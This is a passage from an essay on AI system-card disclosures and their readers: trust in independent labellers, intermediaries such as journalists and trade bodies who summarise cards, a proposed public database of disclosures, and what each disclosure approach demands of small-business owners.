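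Independent bodies that write disclosures also have to earn trust. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed views on whether companies should certify themselves or leave it to a third party. One interviewee wanted a central scheme so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, acceptance depended on trust in the platform and its labelling method, and wrong labels easily damaged that trust. A new testing body could likewise lose its advantage over developers by issuing a few wrong grades.

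### Readers who act for others

Most people who benefit from a disclosure don't need to read it. Suppose the firm that sells the shop its chatbot has 500 customers like it. If each owner read the Fable card, they would spend 2,250 hours in total. If one employee of the firm read it instead and chose a safer setting, all the owners would get a better chatbot without having to know about the card, and the reading time would average about 32 seconds per shop.

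Journalists and commentators also give people less to read by summarising the card. Zvi Mowshowitz's post about it, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, is 4,544 words long, about 7% of the card's length. It concentrates on what has changed since earlier models, so it suits people who follow AI closely. A trade body could write a different summary for shops, and a consumer magazine could write one for parents. Each would choose what its own readers need, which a single summary by the developer could not do for all of them.

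In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) rewrote technical descriptions of a language model in everyday terms, including how it predicts words and where its training data came from. They accept that the result is too simple for AI researchers, but they wrote it so that policymakers could ask sensible follow-up questions. Buyers who can ask the supplier such questions may not need the card to answer them.

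These intermediaries have limits too. A journalist may prefer a frightening result about weapons to a dull one about invoices, and a software firm may choose a cheaper model over a more reliable one if its customers can't tell the difference. Intermediaries also can't pass on what developers don't publish, and no one could work out an everyday error rate from the Fable card.

Standard formats would make disclosures much easier for analysts, reporters and trade bodies to compare. NTIA suggests that the US government could help people find AI disclosures as it does with EDGAR, the public database of company filings. Few small investors read those filings, but analysts and reporters do, and if a company hides a loss, one of them may notice. With a similar database of AI disclosures, a trade body could spend an afternoon comparing how long every developer keeps user data.

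### What each view needs from readers

Ordinary users have the least to do if disclosures stay focused on catastrophic risk. This approach needs specialists who read the results closely and somebody with the power to act on what they find. The public could then benefit without reading any system cards, as people benefit from aircraft inspections they never read about. But if regulators and evaluators don't act on the results, having more people read them probably won't make up for it, because customers can't protect themselves from someone else's cyberattack by switching chatbots.

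Rebuilding disclosures around users' concerns is the most demanding approach, because owners would have to see the information when they choose or use a product, understand it, believe a company they may distrust, and then act differently. Bogucka and colleagues' results suggest that owners could understand the information, but the warning experiment casts doubt on whether they would act on it. Supporters could defend this approach more easily if they wrote for the chatbot firm and the trade body as well as the shop, since those readers have more time and more power to change the product.

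Separate documents are useful only if readers trust their author more than the developer and know what a label leaves out. It is plausible that readers would trust independent experts more than the developer, but doubtful that they would trust governments more. Getting readers to understand what a label leaves out could be harder. An owner who takes a badge awarded for good management as proof of accurate answers, and stops checking refunds, would be worse off than one who had never seen the badge.
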